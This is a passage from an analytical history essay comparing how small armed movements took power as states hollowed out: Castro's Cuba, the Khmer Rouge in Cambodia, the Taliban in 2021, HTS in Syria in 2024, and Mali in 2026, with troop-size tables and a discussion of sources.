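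The rebels mostly avoided the cities and cut the roads and railways between them. *Time* reported in *Into the Third Year* (1958) that Castro dominated a third of the island by the start of December, while Batista still held every sizeable city. The first large town to fall was Sancti Spíritus, on 23 December. Some garrisons resisted hard. At Yaguajay, 250 soldiers under Captain Alfredo Abon Lee held out for eleven days against about twice as many rebels.

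By most estimates, Guevara had 300 to 400 fighters at Santa Clara, the capital of Las Villas, not counting his allies, and faced 3,000 to 4,000 soldiers. Batista had sent an armoured train with several hundred men and a large stock of weapons. The rebels derailed it on 29 December and its troops surrendered. According to some accounts, officers on the train had already agreed to give it up. Parts of the garrison were still holding out when Batista left the country.

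On 28 December, Cantillo met Castro and agreed to turn the army against Batista. A White House briefing on 31 December, quoted in an *Editorial Note* on the crisis, reported that Cantillo had pulled his garrisons back to Santiago and might be planning to bargain. Instead of turning on Batista, Cantillo went to Havana and let him escape. Batista flew to the Dominican Republic at about three in the morning on 1 January 1959, after a New Year's Eve party, which is why some histories give the date as 31 December.

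Cantillo tried to set up a new government. Castro refused to recognise it and called another general strike, and this time people responded. Colonel Ramón Barquín, jailed since leading the 1956 conspiracy, came out to take command of the army and handed it to the rebels. Guevara and Cienfuegos occupied the main bases in Havana within about two days. Carrington notes in *Civil Resistance or Rebellion* (2013) that crowds filled the streets only after Batista had fled.

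US officials did not expect Batista to fall so soon. On 24 November, American intelligence agencies concluded in the State Department's *The Situation in Cuba* (1958) that Castro probably could not overthrow the government in the next few months. On the evening of 31 December, nine hours before Batista left, the embassy still believed, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Cuba to the Department of State* (1958), that the army had recovered several towns in the previous three days.

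### Guevara's mountains and Sweig's cities

Guevara kept a diary during the war and later published edited versions of it. In his account, a small guerrilla army with peasant support defeated a professional one, and he turned this into a model for other countries in his foco theory. He divided the movement into the *sierra*, the fighters in the mountains, and the *llano* (the plains), the mostly middle-class activists in the towns, whom he considered not revolutionary enough.

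The urban underground plays a much larger part in Sweig's documents. In 1957 the guerrillas depended on it completely for weapons, ammunition, food, medicine, clothing, money and publicity. País was also trying to build a militia in every province, organise workers and professionals, and open another guerrilla front. Urban leaders made many of the movement's main decisions until mid-1958. Guevara strongly disliked these leaders, but Ricardo Alarcón, a former student organiser who became president of Cuba's National Assembly, told Sweig that Guevara "really didn't know what he was talking about" on that subject.

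The underground did not run smoothly either. País often did not know whom to write to in other provinces, and organisers there answered slowly or not at all. The police killed him in July 1957, when he was 22. His network's value to Castro is clearest from the fate of the men of the *Corinthia*, who landed in the same province without local help and were dead within days.

Sweig's account warrants caution. Times Higher Education's *Pair of Castro heroes or just Cuban heels?* (2002) points out that earlier historians had already reassessed the underground's role. The Cuban state controls the archive, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Council Fellow Julia Sweig Debunks the Mythology* describes Sweig as the only scholar with access to the complete collection, so others cannot easily check her reading. Her study also covers mainly the period up to mid-1958, so it can explain how the guerrillas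 survived but much less about why the army gave up six months later.

By that time the guerrillas in the mountains were covering their own expenses. In July 1958 Fidel Castro's brother Raúl, who had opened a second front in northern Oriente in March, imposed a 10 percent tax on farming, forestry, livestock and mining in the area he held. He wrote that he hoped to cover all the movement's expenses from there. López Acón found that Raúl's front was spending more than 5,000 pesos a day by the end of the year (a peso was worth one US dollar), though it had arrived with less than 5,000 in total. Guevara's description of a self-sufficient guerrilla army therefore fits late 1958 fairly well, but it leaves out how that army got through 1957.

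The movement's size is hard to establish for the same reason. The famous figure of 300 covers only the fighters in the Sierra Maestra, not Raúl's front or the underground. In July 1958 an American consul visited Raúl's territory and found a separate government and an area full of armed men. He wrote in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Cuba to the Department of State* that officials had probably underestimated the movement. The CIA's *The Cuban Political Dilemma* (1958) put the rebels at "upwards of 5,000" in early November, while the encyclopedia article *Cuban Revolution* gives 3,000 for 1958.

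| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Granma* landing party, December 1956 | 82 | Almost all accounts |
| Survivors who regrouped | 12 to about 20 | The low figure is the official legend |
| Rebels at El Uvero, May 1957 | 80–127 | Guevara gave the low figure |
| Rebels in the Sierra Maestra, summer 1958 | About 300 | Castro's figure |
| All armed rebels, 1958 | 3,000 to more than 5,000 | *Cuban Revolution*; CIA, for November |
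| Government soldiers, 1958 | 20,000–46,000 | *Cuban Revolution*; Time, for December |
| Urban underground | Unknown | No reliable count |

The low figure for the army is probably too low for the end of the war. Barquín later estimated that 10,000 recent recruits made up a quarter of the army, which implies a total of about 40,000.

### Neither at war nor bankrupt

Cuba does not fit the structural sequence in which war or debt leads to a disobedient army. It had no foreign war, and the rebels failed when they tried to ruin the government in late 1957 by burning sugar cane, under the slogan "Batista without a harvest or a harvest without Batista". López Acón reports that Cuba produced 5.74 million tons of sugar in 1958, up from 4.8 million the year before. The campaign's main effect may have been to keep thousands of soldiers guarding fields.

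The army's collapse was also not due to a lack of money for weapons. The New York Times noted that Batista had already paid for the 1,950 rifles that Washington withheld. The soldiers who would not die for eighty pesos were being paid, unlike Mobutu's troops in Zaire.

The war did become expensive. In December 1958 the CIA described Cuba's economy as "hitherto prosperous" but strained by military spending, and Batista had put a new levy on sugar. He had also run down foreign reserves during the 1950s, partly to pay for public works. But these pressures came mostly from the insurgency or from Batista's own choices, and they had not made the state insolvent.

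Batista lacked people willing to take risks for him. A state like his can be called hollow, because it pays its staff and holds its buildings but its defenders will not fight for it when fighting becomes dangerous. A ruler can hollow out his own state without any outside shock. If he took power by a coup, he has good reason to fear another, so he promotes friends and removes capable officers. The army then performs badly, which encourages more plots and more purges. In the terms of *No Other Way Out*, Batista's government was patrimonial, meaning that it rested on personal loyalty. Such loyalty tends to last only as long as the ruler looks likely to survive.

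Batista became just as isolated outside the army. In May 1957 Judge Manuel Urrutia, whom Castro later made president, ruled that rebels on trial had acted within their constitutional rights because Batista held power illegally. Business leaders had welcomed the 1952 coup, but many grew tired of the corruption and violence. José Bosch, head of the Bacardí rum company, was probably the rebels' largest financial backer. According to research that López Acón cites, 36 of the 41 sugar mills in Oriente were paying the rebels' tax by the autumn of 1958.

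Not all of these owners had changed sides. Pastora Núñez, who collected the tax, recalled that one mill's representative insulted her but agreed to pay when she said the rebels would destroy his cane. American companies refused at first, but most eventually paid. Even José López Vilaboy, an airline owner and business partner of Batista, told him to his face that the army was "of no use" and that his airfields had less trouble without soldiers. In the last weeks of the year, the sugar mill owners' association asked Batista to resign.

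Some of the evidence that Cuba's state was weak comes from well before it fell, especially the 1956 conspiracy and the Cienfuegos mutiny. But many dictators promote their friends and survive plots, and this case cannot show how many of them were as weak as Batista. It does show that an army can stop defending its government even if that government has not lost a war or run out of money.

### Cuba on the five features

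Cuba fits the war condition worst of all, since Batista fought only the insurgents.

The elite split deeply, but in stages. Officers were conspiring against Batista before the *Granma* sailed, so the guerrillas did not cause the first break. Most business leaders deserted him in 1958, when the rebels could already tax or burn their property, and the insurgency clearly caused much of that shift.

The army had serious weaknesses from the start, but most of it obeyed orders until the summer of 1958. Widespread refusal to fight followed the guerrillas' success, which supports the view that a vanguard can help create the conditions it needs to seize power. The evidence for that view would be stronger if the army had been well led.

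The rebels had no major patron. Costa Rican and Venezuelan leaders sent some arms, and exiles gave money. López Acón counts seventeen flights between Miami and Raúl's front from May to December 1958, at least nine of them carrying weapons or other equipment. According to notes by Gleason (1958), the head of the CIA said at a meeting in October that smugglers were bringing in large quantities of munitions on small boats. Wardlaw thought that most of the rebels' equipment came from Cuban soldiers, who lost it in battle or sold it. The most important patron in the war was Batista's, the United States, which stopped arming him nine months before he fell.

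In two years the rebels grew from about 20 fighters to several thousand, still fewer than one in a thousand Cubans. Most of that growth came in the last six months, after the army had begun to withdraw. The few hundred guerrillas of the popular story held out in the mountains, but a much larger coalition took over the country.

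## Cambodia, 1967–1975: a small party carried by a foreign war

Unlike Castro's rebels, who won without a major patron, the Khmer Rouge had two, North Vietnam and China. At the start of 1970 they were a few thousand guerrillas at most, and they had been losing for two years. That spring, Prince Sihanouk allied with them after a coup removed him as head of state, and a North Vietnamese invasion gained them territory. Five years later they ruled Cambodia. Because the party fought first with little foreign help and then with a great deal, the case is a good test of how much of a vanguard's victory is due to outsiders.

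### A rebellion that was failing

Cambodia's communist party grew out of the Vietnamese-led war against French rule. Mosyakov's *The Khmer Rouge and the Vietnamese Communists*, a study based on Soviet archives, reports that when the war ended in 1954, the Vietnamese withdrew from Cambodia and offered about 2,000 of their Cambodian allies refuge in North Vietnam. The party nearly disappeared. Sieu Heng, who ran its work among the peasants, was secretly helping the police and exposed almost all its activists between 1955 and 1959. A former official recalled that the party's documents fitted into a schoolbag. No more than 20 people attended the 1963 congress that made Saloth Sar, later known as Pol Pot, general secretary. He belonged to the party's urban wing, which Sieu Heng's betrayal had damaged less.

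Prince Norodom Sihanouk, Cambodia's head of state, was more useful to North Vietnam than the Cambodian communist party was. He was officially neutral, but he let the Vietnamese communists keep bases near the border and bring in weapons through the port of Sihanoukville. Hanoi therefore discouraged the Cambodian party from fighting him.

The first serious revolt was unplanned. In 1967 the prime minister, General Lon Nol, sent soldiers to buy up the rice harvest at a low official price, because farmers were selling it illegally to the Vietnamese communists. On 2 April villagers around Samlaut, in the western province of Battambang, attacked a tax-collecting party. Local communists probably helped the revolt spread. The army killed hundreds of peasants in putting it down.

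The party began its own insurgency in January 1968 with at most 4,000 to 5,000 followers. It may have had some foreign help. A Cambodian official told Soviet diplomats that the rebels carried modern Chinese weapons, some of them found in boxes addressed to a textile factory where Chinese experts worked, though he had an obvious motive to blame foreigners. Mosyakov thinks Hanoi also gave some aid, while other accounts say it mostly ignored the rebels. Even so, Mosyakov writes that the party lost heavily over the next two years and had no hope of taking power. The army kept obeying the government and Sihanouk kept his following in the countryside, although in Guevara's theory a band that survives for two years should expose the government's weakness.

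### The prince joins his enemies

The government then split for reasons that had little to do with the Khmer Rouge. By 1969 perhaps 50,000 Vietnamese communist troops were living in Cambodia, which angered the army and many educated townspeople. The illegal rice trade was costing the state money. In March 1969 the United States began secretly bombing the Vietnamese bases.

A year later, while Sihanouk was abroad, crowds sacked the North Vietnamese and Viet Cong embassies in Phnom Penh. Lon Nol's government gave the Vietnamese forces three days to leave the country. On 18 March 1970 the National Assembly voted to remove Sihanouk from office. Many people have accused the United States of arranging the coup, but nobody has produced conclusive evidence.

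Sihanouk went to Beijing, and North Vietnam's prime minister flew there and persuaded him to ally himself with the Khmer Rouge, whose best-known leaders he had tried to arrest three years earlier. Sihanouk became head of a National United Front and of a government in exile, and called on Cambodians by radio to resist Lon Nol. Mosyakov considers this the turning point. Thousands of peasants who had known the Khmer Rouge as the prince's enemies now saw them as his defenders.

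### North Vietnam does the fighting

Between 45,000 and 60,000 Vietnamese communist troops attacked the Cambodian army on 29 March 1970. The Cambodian army had about 35,000 men and had spent much of the 1960s building roads and dams. By June it had lost the north-east.

The Khmer Rouge had apparently asked North Vietnam to invade. In 1978 Vietnam's deputy foreign minister, Nguyen Co Thach, told East German officials that Pol Pot's deputy, Nuon Chea, had requested help and that "we have liberated five provinces of Cambodia in ten days". By then Vietnam was fighting a border war with the Khmer Rouge, so Thach had reason to stress how much Vietnam had helped them. North Vietnam would probably have invaded without the request, since Lon Nol had closed Sihanoukville to its supplies and ordered its troops out.

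American and South Vietnamese troops crossed the border at the end of April to destroy the Vietnamese communist bases. The communists had already moved many of their supplies, and they shifted their operations deeper into Cambodia, where they could reach more villages.

Vietnamese communist forces turned captured districts over to the Khmer Rouge to govern. They opened training centres and placed Cambodian recruits in Vietnamese units to gain experience, then released them to form their own units. The Khmer Rouge fielded small auxiliary units until 1972, then battalions and regiments, and from mid-1974 divisions. Vietnam's official history of the war claims that its Cambodian allies grew from ten guerrilla teams to 20,000 full-time soldiers in two months. Estimates from the Cambodian government's side were lower, at 12,000 to 15,000 by the end of 1970, but even that was about three times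 the force of 1968. These numbers are a poor measure of enthusiasm for the Khmer Rouge, because it could tax and conscript the villages it governed.

The Vietnamese fought the main battles too. In August 1971 Lon Nol launched an offensive called Chenla II to reopen the road to Kompong Thom, a city north of the capital. The Vietnamese and the Khmer Rouge counterattacked and destroyed about ten of his battalions, and the government never regained the initiative. HistoryNet attributes the loss of the government's best troops to the North Vietnamese army, while the Khmer Rouge were still building their strength.

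### Soldiers who existed on paper

Lon Nol's government, which became the Khmer Republic in October 1970, had support in the towns at first. A call for 10,000 volunteers brought in about 70,000, many of them students. Recruits trained for a few weeks at most and rode to the front in requisitioned trucks. By June 1970 the army had 110,000 men, and in 1971 Lon Nol asked the United States to help him build a force of 600,000.

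The pay system could not cope with this growth. Each commander drew up his own unit's payroll and handed out the money, and nobody above him could check that the men on the list existed. GAO's *Payment of Phantom Troops in the Cambodian Military Forces*, a report by the US Congress's auditors from early 1973, describes a Cambodian count in July 1971 that found at most 231,000 soldiers when the payroll listed 253,000. The count included 46,000 men whose commanders said they were ill, on leave or otherwise absent. The army's personnel officers thought at least half of these men were invented. If they were right, nearly 18 percent of the soldiers on the payroll did not exist.

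Other estimates varied widely. American auditors who watched soldiers being paid in January 1972 put the padding at 6 to 8 percent. A year later, the head of the American team that delivered military equipment put it at 10 to 15 percent. Cambodia's information minister said the government had at times paid as many as 100,000 nonexistent soldiers, about a third of the payroll at its peak.

American money made the fraud easier, which shows that a patron can weaken an army while funding it. The United States paid for a third of Cambodia's military budget in 1972, and the GAO doubted that the republic could have financed fraud on the minister's scale by itself.

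| Date | Khmer Rouge and their Cambodian allies | Government army |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970 | About 1,000 to 5,000 | 35,000 |
| End of 1970 | 12,000–15,000 | More than 110,000 |
| 1972 | 35,000–40,000 | 232,000 on the payroll in January, 300,000 in November (GAO) |
| 1973 | Perhaps 40,000–50,000 regulars; over 200,000 with militia | 282,000 on the payroll in January (GAO) |
| 1975 | 40,000–70,000 | 250,000 officially, probably about 180,000 |

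The 1973 estimate of regulars is interpolated from the figures for 1972 and 1975. The figure of 200,000, from the historian Ben Kiernan, includes village militia, which most of the other estimates leave out.

Historians have generally judged the republic corrupt, incompetent and disunited, and its harshest critics say it was doomed from the start. *The relational archive of the Khmer Republic (1970–1975)* asks whether there is another side to the story. That side includes the volunteers of 1970 and the republic's survival for five years against enemies who at first outnumbered its army. Its soldiers were poorly paid and had to buy their own food, but many fought hard.

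### Did the bombing create the Khmer Rouge?

American aircraft bombed Cambodia from March 1969 until 15 August 1973, when Congress forced them to stop. They first targeted Vietnamese bases near the border. After the coup they attacked across the eastern half of the country, increasingly in support of Lon Nol's army. Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights organisation, reports that nearly half of the bombs fell in the last six months, as the Khmer Rouge closed in on Phnom Penh. In one of the deadliest strikes, in August 1973, a B-52 mistakenly dropped 30 tons of bombs on Neak Luong, a town held by the government. A market worker told The Intercept (2023) that the strike killed her uncle and two of her nephews.

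Kiernan and the journalist William Shawcross argue that the bombing drove Cambodians into the Khmer Rouge. *Making More Enemies than We Kill?* (Kiernan and Owen, 2015) notes that the movement grew during the bombing, from perhaps 1,000 guerrillas in 1969 to more than 200,000 troops and militia in 1973. The paper estimates that the bombing killed between 50,000 and 150,000 people. Communist recruiters could show villagers the damage and offer them a way to fight back.

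Critics reply that other causes explain the growth better. North Vietnam's invasion and Sihanouk's appeal both came in the spring of 1970, and the movement grew several times larger within months. It had already reached 35,000 to 40,000 by 1972, before the heaviest bombing. Comparing 1,000 guerrillas with 200,000 troops and militia also exaggerates the increase, because only the second figure includes part-time village guards. The republic's own actions also gave villagers reasons to hate it. In WGBH's *Disasterous consequences of the Cambodian military's incompetence*, a former government soldier, Sok Sarren, recalls that when his colonel called in Cambodian planes, they hit villagers nearly a kilometre from the enemy.

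The bombing also killed many Khmer Rouge fighters. The US Air Force claimed to have killed 16,000 of the 25,500 besieging Phnom Penh in 1973. It was judging its own work, and nobody could count bodies behind enemy lines, but the attack on the capital did fail. Tufts University's *Cambodia* concludes that the 1973 bombing delayed the city's fall but helped the communists recruit and strengthened the party's hard-liners.

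For several years the debate also relied on a mistaken estimate, published in 2006, of the tonnage of bombs dropped on Cambodia. Shawcross had put the total at 539,129 tons in 1979, as The Cambodia Daily notes, and Kiernan reached almost the same number ten years later. After researchers obtained the Pentagon's computer records of air missions, Owen and Kiernan used them to calculate a total of 2.7 million tons, which would be more than American aircraft dropped in all of the Second World War. Their 2006 article, *Bombs Over Cambodia*, suggested that Cambodia might be the most heavily bombed country in history.

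The anthropologist Holly High found the problem while working on the records for Laos. One of the two Pentagon databases gave a bomb weight for each mission, and every weight ended in zero. High and her colleagues Curran and Robinson concluded that someone had multiplied the whole column by ten. Their 2014 paper, *Electronic Records of the Air War Over Southeast Asia*, confirmed that the tonnages, once divided by ten, were close to those in older published accounts. Kiernan and Owen had already cut their estimate to about 500,000 tons in 2010.

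Kiernan and Owen were still puzzled that a tenfold error had inflated the total only about fivefold. This could happen if the error affected only one of the databases and that database held about half the true tonnage, since ten times 250,000 tons, plus another 250,000, is 2.75 million. They did not have the data to check this.

The correction removes one argument for a higher death toll, because the 2006 article based that argument on the fivefold increase in tonnage. It matters much less to the argument about recruitment. Half a million tons is still about three times what the United States dropped on Japan in the Second World War, and the effect on recruitment depends on where the bombs fell and what survivors did next.

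The best evidence on those points comes from Vietnam. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas tracked who controlled individual settlements at several points in time. The Air Force bombed places where the insurgents were already strong, so bombing could look like a cause of insurgent control when it was a result. To correct for this, they matched bombed settlements with similar ones that had not been bombed, and used statistical methods designed to isolate bombing that did not depend on the insurgents' strength. They found that bombing civilians shifted control towards the insurgents.

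This makes Kiernan's argument more plausible, but insurgents can gain control of a village without recruiting anyone there, because officials run away or opponents flee to the cities. About two million Cambodians left the countryside during the war, many of them for areas the government held. Comparing villages also cannot show whether the Khmer Rouge would have won without any bombing. The bombing probably brought them recruits, especially in 1973, but it cannot explain why they grew so quickly in 1970.

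### Winning after the Vietnamese left

In January 1973 North Vietnam signed a peace agreement with the United States in Paris and promised to withdraw its forces from Cambodia. It urged the Khmer Rouge to negotiate with Lon Nol, but they refused. In April North Vietnam's leader, Le Duan, admitted to the Soviet ambassador that "the initiative in Cambodian affairs is not in our hands". The Khmer Rouge now did most of their own fighting, including the failed attack on Phnom Penh that year.

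If patrons decide who wins, a group should stall or collapse when its patron leaves. The Khmer Rouge stalled in 1973 but did not collapse, which suggests that by then they had a capable organisation of their own. But Mosyakov finds that heavy losses that year convinced Pol Pot he could not take the capital without more military aid. According to Thach, China refused to help, so Nuon Chea again asked Hanoi, which agreed. Thach was speaking in 1978, when Vietnam and China were also on bad terms, and the Wilson Center describes Chinese aid to the Khmer Rouge from 1970 onwards as massive. China may have refused one request rather than all aid.

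The republic depended just as heavily on the United States. American laws barred military advisers from Cambodia and limited the number of US officials there to 200. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told the first head of the military aid team not to think of victory but to "just keep it alive". After the bombing stopped, the United States sent more ammunition instead. Military aid rose from $131 million in the 1973 budget year to $414 million in 1974, and 87 percent of the 1974 money went on ammunition. In the 1975 budget year aid fell to $254 million, and the army could no longer pay for the firepower it had learned to rely on.

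The Khmer Rouge began their final offensive on 1 January 1975. They soon blocked the Mekong River, Phnom Penh's main supply route, and the capital had to rely on airlifts. Its population had grown from 600,000 to nearly two million, mostly because of refugees. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for another $222 million in military aid, but Congress did not approve it. Lon Nol left the country on 1 April, and the American embassy closed on 12 April. By then about 40,000 Khmer Rouge fighters surrounded the city. It had some 20,000 defenders, a small fraction of the republic's official troop numbers. The Khmer Rouge entered Phnom Penh on 17 April.

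The fall is hard to blame on Congress. The republic had survived for twenty months without American bombing, and more ammunition might have delayed its defeat by a few months but would not have reopened the river or replaced the missing soldiers.

In June 1975 Pol Pot visited Hanoi and thanked the Vietnamese for their help, including in the final attack. Back in Phnom Penh, he declared that his movement had won "without any foreign connection or involvement". His first statement was closer to the truth, because North Vietnam had turned a failing rebellion into an army. But power went to Pol Pot, rather than to Sihanouk or to Cambodian communists whom Hanoi had trained, because he had built a party that could take over what others had conquered.

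### What the party's supporters thought they were supporting

The Khmer Rouge fought under Sihanouk's name and kept their own leaders out of sight. Khieu Samphan, a former member of parliament, was officially the commander-in-chief, but Pol Pot directed the war. Sihanouk and Pol Pot were both in Beijing in the spring of 1970, but neither the Chinese nor the Vietnamese told Sihanouk that Pol Pot was there. Sihanouk's followers held important posts in the United Front, but communists filled most of the lower ones, which gave them control of the villages. The party did not publicly acknowledge its existence until September 1977.

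Foreign governments were unsure who led the movement too. In 1973 and 1974 Soviet officials tried to arrange a meeting with Khieu Samphan, believing he was one of its most powerful figures. A Vietnamese official had told them that his leadership was growing stronger, but in 1978 another said that he had been an ordinary party member in the early 1970s. Mosyakov suggests that Hanoi either did not know who was in charge or wanted to keep Moscow away from the real leaders. Hanoi also misjudged Nuon Chea. Le Duan called him "our man" while he was working closely with Pol Pot and misleading the Vietnamese about his plans.

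The party began to show its intentions after the Vietnamese withdrew. From 1973 it reorganised villages into large communes and pushed aside members with ties to Vietnam, some of whom fled. Villagers who disliked the change had few options by then, because the party controlled the weapons and leaving often meant crossing the front line.

A peasant who joined in 1970 to bring back Sihanouk strengthened the party as much as a convinced communist did. An honest poll in the countryside that year might have found a majority for the United Front, but it would have revealed almost nothing about support for communes or for emptying the cities, which the Khmer Rouge did as soon as they won. The Bolsheviks had also used support for soviet government to obtain something else, but they had at least campaigned under their own name, and voters could choose their rivals.

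The party probably would not have attracted many of these people without hiding, even though some peasants hated landlords, tax collectors and the rich in Phnom Penh. Few people joined it when it fought openly against Sihanouk in 1968–1970.

### Cambodia on the five features

War explains what happened in Cambodia better than what happened in Cuba. Until 1973, the Cambodian government's most dangerous enemy was a foreign army fighting for its own reasons, and the Khmer Rouge had not started the war that brought that army into the country.

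The elite split in March 1970, when the government removed Sihanouk as head of state and he joined the rebels. The Khmer Rouge insurgency had added to the tension, but the Vietnamese bases and the quarrel over Sihanouk's foreign policy mattered much more.

The army was badly trained, badly led and smaller than it claimed, but unlike the Petrograd garrison, it did not refuse to fight. Most units that stopped fighting had lost battles or run short of supplies. If a state collapses only when its soldiers stop obeying, this one collapsed in the last days of the war. This is a problem for the view that the state collapses before a small group takes power, unless an army's weakness counts as collapse even while its soldiers obey.

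Patrons mattered more in Cambodia than in Russia or Cuba. North Vietnam supplied the Khmer Rouge with troops, training and territory, and China supplied weapons and a base for Sihanouk. The United States kept the republic in power for five years, but also financed some of its corruption and killed many of its citizens.

The Khmer Rouge began with 1,000 to 5,000 fighters and had 40,000 to 70,000 when they won. Cambodia had about seven million people, so the final force was between one person in 175 and one in 100, a far larger share than the armed rebels made up in Cuba. The party that led them was much smaller, and most Cambodians did not know who its leader was.

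## Afghanistan in 2021 and Syria in 2024: can a collapse be foreseen?

Cambodia's republic fell after its patron cut the aid its army relied on. Two more recent governments fell in a similar way, and in each case the final stage took about eleven days. In August 2021 the Taliban took Kabul from a government that the United States had armed for two decades. In December 2024 rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group based in north-western Syria, took Damascus from Bashar al-Assad. Both armies officially had more soldiers than the forces that beat them. Hardly anyone predicted when either government would collapse, and the Syrian rebels probably did not either.

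### The Afghan army on paper

The fullest official account is *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction. The Pentagon and the State Department gave SIGAR's investigators little help, so the report relies heavily on former Afghan officials, who had reasons to blame Washington or their own president. But few people dispute its basic finding that the Afghan forces still could not sustain themselves after nearly $90 billion in American aid.

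Nobody was sure how many soldiers and police the Afghan government had. As in Cambodia, commanders collected pay for men who did not exist. In 2016 the Star Tribune reported that the US military put the total at 319,595, while one Afghan official estimated about 120,000. A new personnel system later removed 42,000 nonexistent soldiers from the rolls, according to Task & Purpose. Even the corrected figures are a poor guide to how many people could fight on a given day.

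| What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Authorised Afghan soldiers and police | 352,000 |
| Soldiers and police on the rolls, July 2020 | 288,702 |
| Soldiers and police available to fight on a given day | About 180,000 |
| Soldiers among those 180,000 | About 96,000 |
| Core Taliban fighters | About 60,000 |
| Taliban militia holding territory | About 90,000 |

Dividing 352,000 by 60,000 gives the government an advantage of almost six to one. Comparing only its available soldiers with the Taliban's core fighters reduces that to 1.6 to one. The police and the Taliban's militia were roughly equal in number.

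The government's real advantage was its air force, which depended on foreigners. American advisers had expected Afghan mechanics to take over all maintenance of the force's Russian-made helicopters by 2019. The United States then began replacing these with Black Hawks, and the expected date for a self-sufficient air force slipped to 2030 or later. General Sami Sadat told SIGAR that 60 percent of the Black Hawks stopped flying within months after the maintenance contractors left in 2021. The Taliban had cut the roads, so many outposts could get ammunition and food only by air. Contractors had also run the computerised inventory, and after they left, the ministries could barely find out what was in their depots.

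### Surrender by district

On 29 February 2020, in Doha, the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw all its troops and contractors. The Afghan government had no part in the talks, but the United States then pressed it into releasing 5,000 Taliban prisoners. American airstrikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and nearly half of the 2020 strikes came before the signing. Parts of the agreement were secret. Afghan commanders had to work out from what happened on the battlefield when American aircraft would still help them, and the Taliban spread rumours about what else the United States had conceded. Sadat said the ordinary soldier went into "survival mode" and became open to other offers.

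The Taliban first offered surrender terms to small rural posts. *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces* (2021), by the military analyst Jonathan Schroden, reconstructs the process month by month. The government controlled 217 districts in November 2017 and 129 in April 2021, when President Joe Biden confirmed the US withdrawal. In May, village elders in Laghman province brought the Taliban's terms to seven outposts. One elder recalled telling the men that their situation was bad and that "reinforcements aren't coming". At least 120 soldiers and police handed over their weapons in return for safe passage.

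Each such surrender made the elders' next message more believable, because soldiers could see on their phones which posts had given up and whether anyone had come to help. The model of regime change does not include this step.

Biden said that the Afghan forces were not willing to fight. Schroden disagrees, and the casualties are evidence for his view. Unofficial reports in early June put them at up to 100 Afghans killed or wounded a day, including civilians. But by 15 August, when President Ashraf Ghani fled, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved. The seventh, in Helmand, fought for two more days. Thirty-three of the 34 provinces fell within ten days.

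Ghani had made things worse by changing commanders often and choosing loyalists, much as Batista did. Ghani's rival Abdullah Abdullah had held a separate presidential inauguration in March 2020. A former interior minister told SIGAR that "nobody wanted to die for Ghani."

CNAS's *Why America Can't Build Allied Armies* (2021) calls the Afghan army's collapse close to normal for forces that the United States has built, and compares it with Saigon in 1975 and Mosul in 2014. South Korea is the main exception, but its army took decades to build. The comparison suggests that an army built by a patron can look strong only until the patron leaves.

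### Eleven days in Syria

Assad's army, like Afghanistan's, depended on foreign support. By 2015 it was losing the civil war that had begun in 2011, and Russian aircraft, Iranian-backed militias and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, rescued it. With their help the army retook Aleppo in 2016, after more than four years of fighting in the city. A ceasefire between Russia and Turkey froze most of the front in March 2020.

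Syria's army then decayed while it seemed to be winning. The currency collapsed, and by some reports an ordinary soldier earned about $20 a month. Soldiers paid their officers to let them stay at home, and units lived off money from checkpoints and smuggling. Many of the government's most committed supporters had lost sons and received very little in return.

By late 2024 Assad's three backers, Russia, Iran and Hezbollah, were all busy with other conflicts. Russia had been fighting in Ukraine since 2022. Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its commanders that autumn, and Hezbollah had brought fighters home from Syria. Israeli strikes had also killed senior Iranian officers in Damascus. The ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah took effect on 27 November, the same day that HTS and its allies attacked west of Aleppo.

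They held most of Aleppo by 30 November. The army made its most serious stand around Hama, with some Russian air support, and lost the city on 5 December. Assad had announced a 50 percent pay rise for soldiers the day before. Iran began to evacuate its personnel. In the south, former rebels who had made peace with the government in 2018 took up arms again and seized Daraa on 6 December. Homs fell on the night of 7 December, and southern fighters were among the first to enter Damascus. Assad flew to Moscow on 8 December. By then, thousands of his soldiers had taken off their uniforms or crossed into Iraq.

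It is hard to say how much of the Syrian collapse HTS caused. HTS had to break the army's front at Aleppo, and a weaker force might have failed there. But after Hama the army mostly stopped fighting, and southern groups that HTS did not command helped bring down the government.

### The victors were not tiny

By 2021 the Taliban were closer to a rival state than to Castro's few hundred men in the Sierra Maestra. They had ruled most of Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001, and they were again collecting taxes and running courts across much of the countryside. Pakistan gave their leaders refuge and helped the group recruit and train fighters.

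HTS was smaller, with an estimated strength of about 10,000 to 30,000 fighters in 2024. Since 2017 a civilian administration linked to HTS had governed much of Idlib province, collecting taxes and running a border crossing. HTS had used the years after the ceasefire to train a more regular army. Turkish troops in the north-west made a government offensive there risky, though Turkey listed HTS as a terrorist organisation and was never its patron in the way North Vietnam was the Khmer Rouge's.

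| Feature | Afghanistan, 2021 | Syria, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| War besides the one against the victor | Little, apart from a local branch of Islamic State | Thirteen years of war with several opponents, plus Israeli air strikes |
| Elite split | Open, with rival inaugurations in 2020 | No open break before the offensive |
| State of the army | Surrendering post by post from May | Poorly paid and depleted, but in place until Aleppo fell |
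| Government's patron | The United States, which left | Russia, Iran and Hezbollah, all distracted |
| Victor's foreign help | Pakistan above all | Turkish protection of its territory |
| Size of the victor | About 60,000 core fighters, plus militia | 10,000–30,000, plus allies |

A state can collapse without its elite visibly splitting first. In Syria, Assad's generals and ministers stayed publicly loyal almost to the end, so their behavior gave no warning.

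### Mali, 2026

An army can also survive a blow like the fall of Aleppo, at least for a time. Mali's military rulers rely on Russian troops. On 25 April 2026, JNIM, a coalition linked to al-Qaeda, and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), made up mainly of Tuareg separatists, attacked across the country. DW names five garrison towns that they struck at the same time. A suicide bomber killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara. The president, Assimi Goïta, did not appear until 28 April, as Chatham House's *Mali attacks show security cannot be delivered by military means alone* (2026) notes. In the northern town of Kidal, Malian and Russian troops negotiated an escorted withdrawal, according to EUISS, the European Union's security studies institute.

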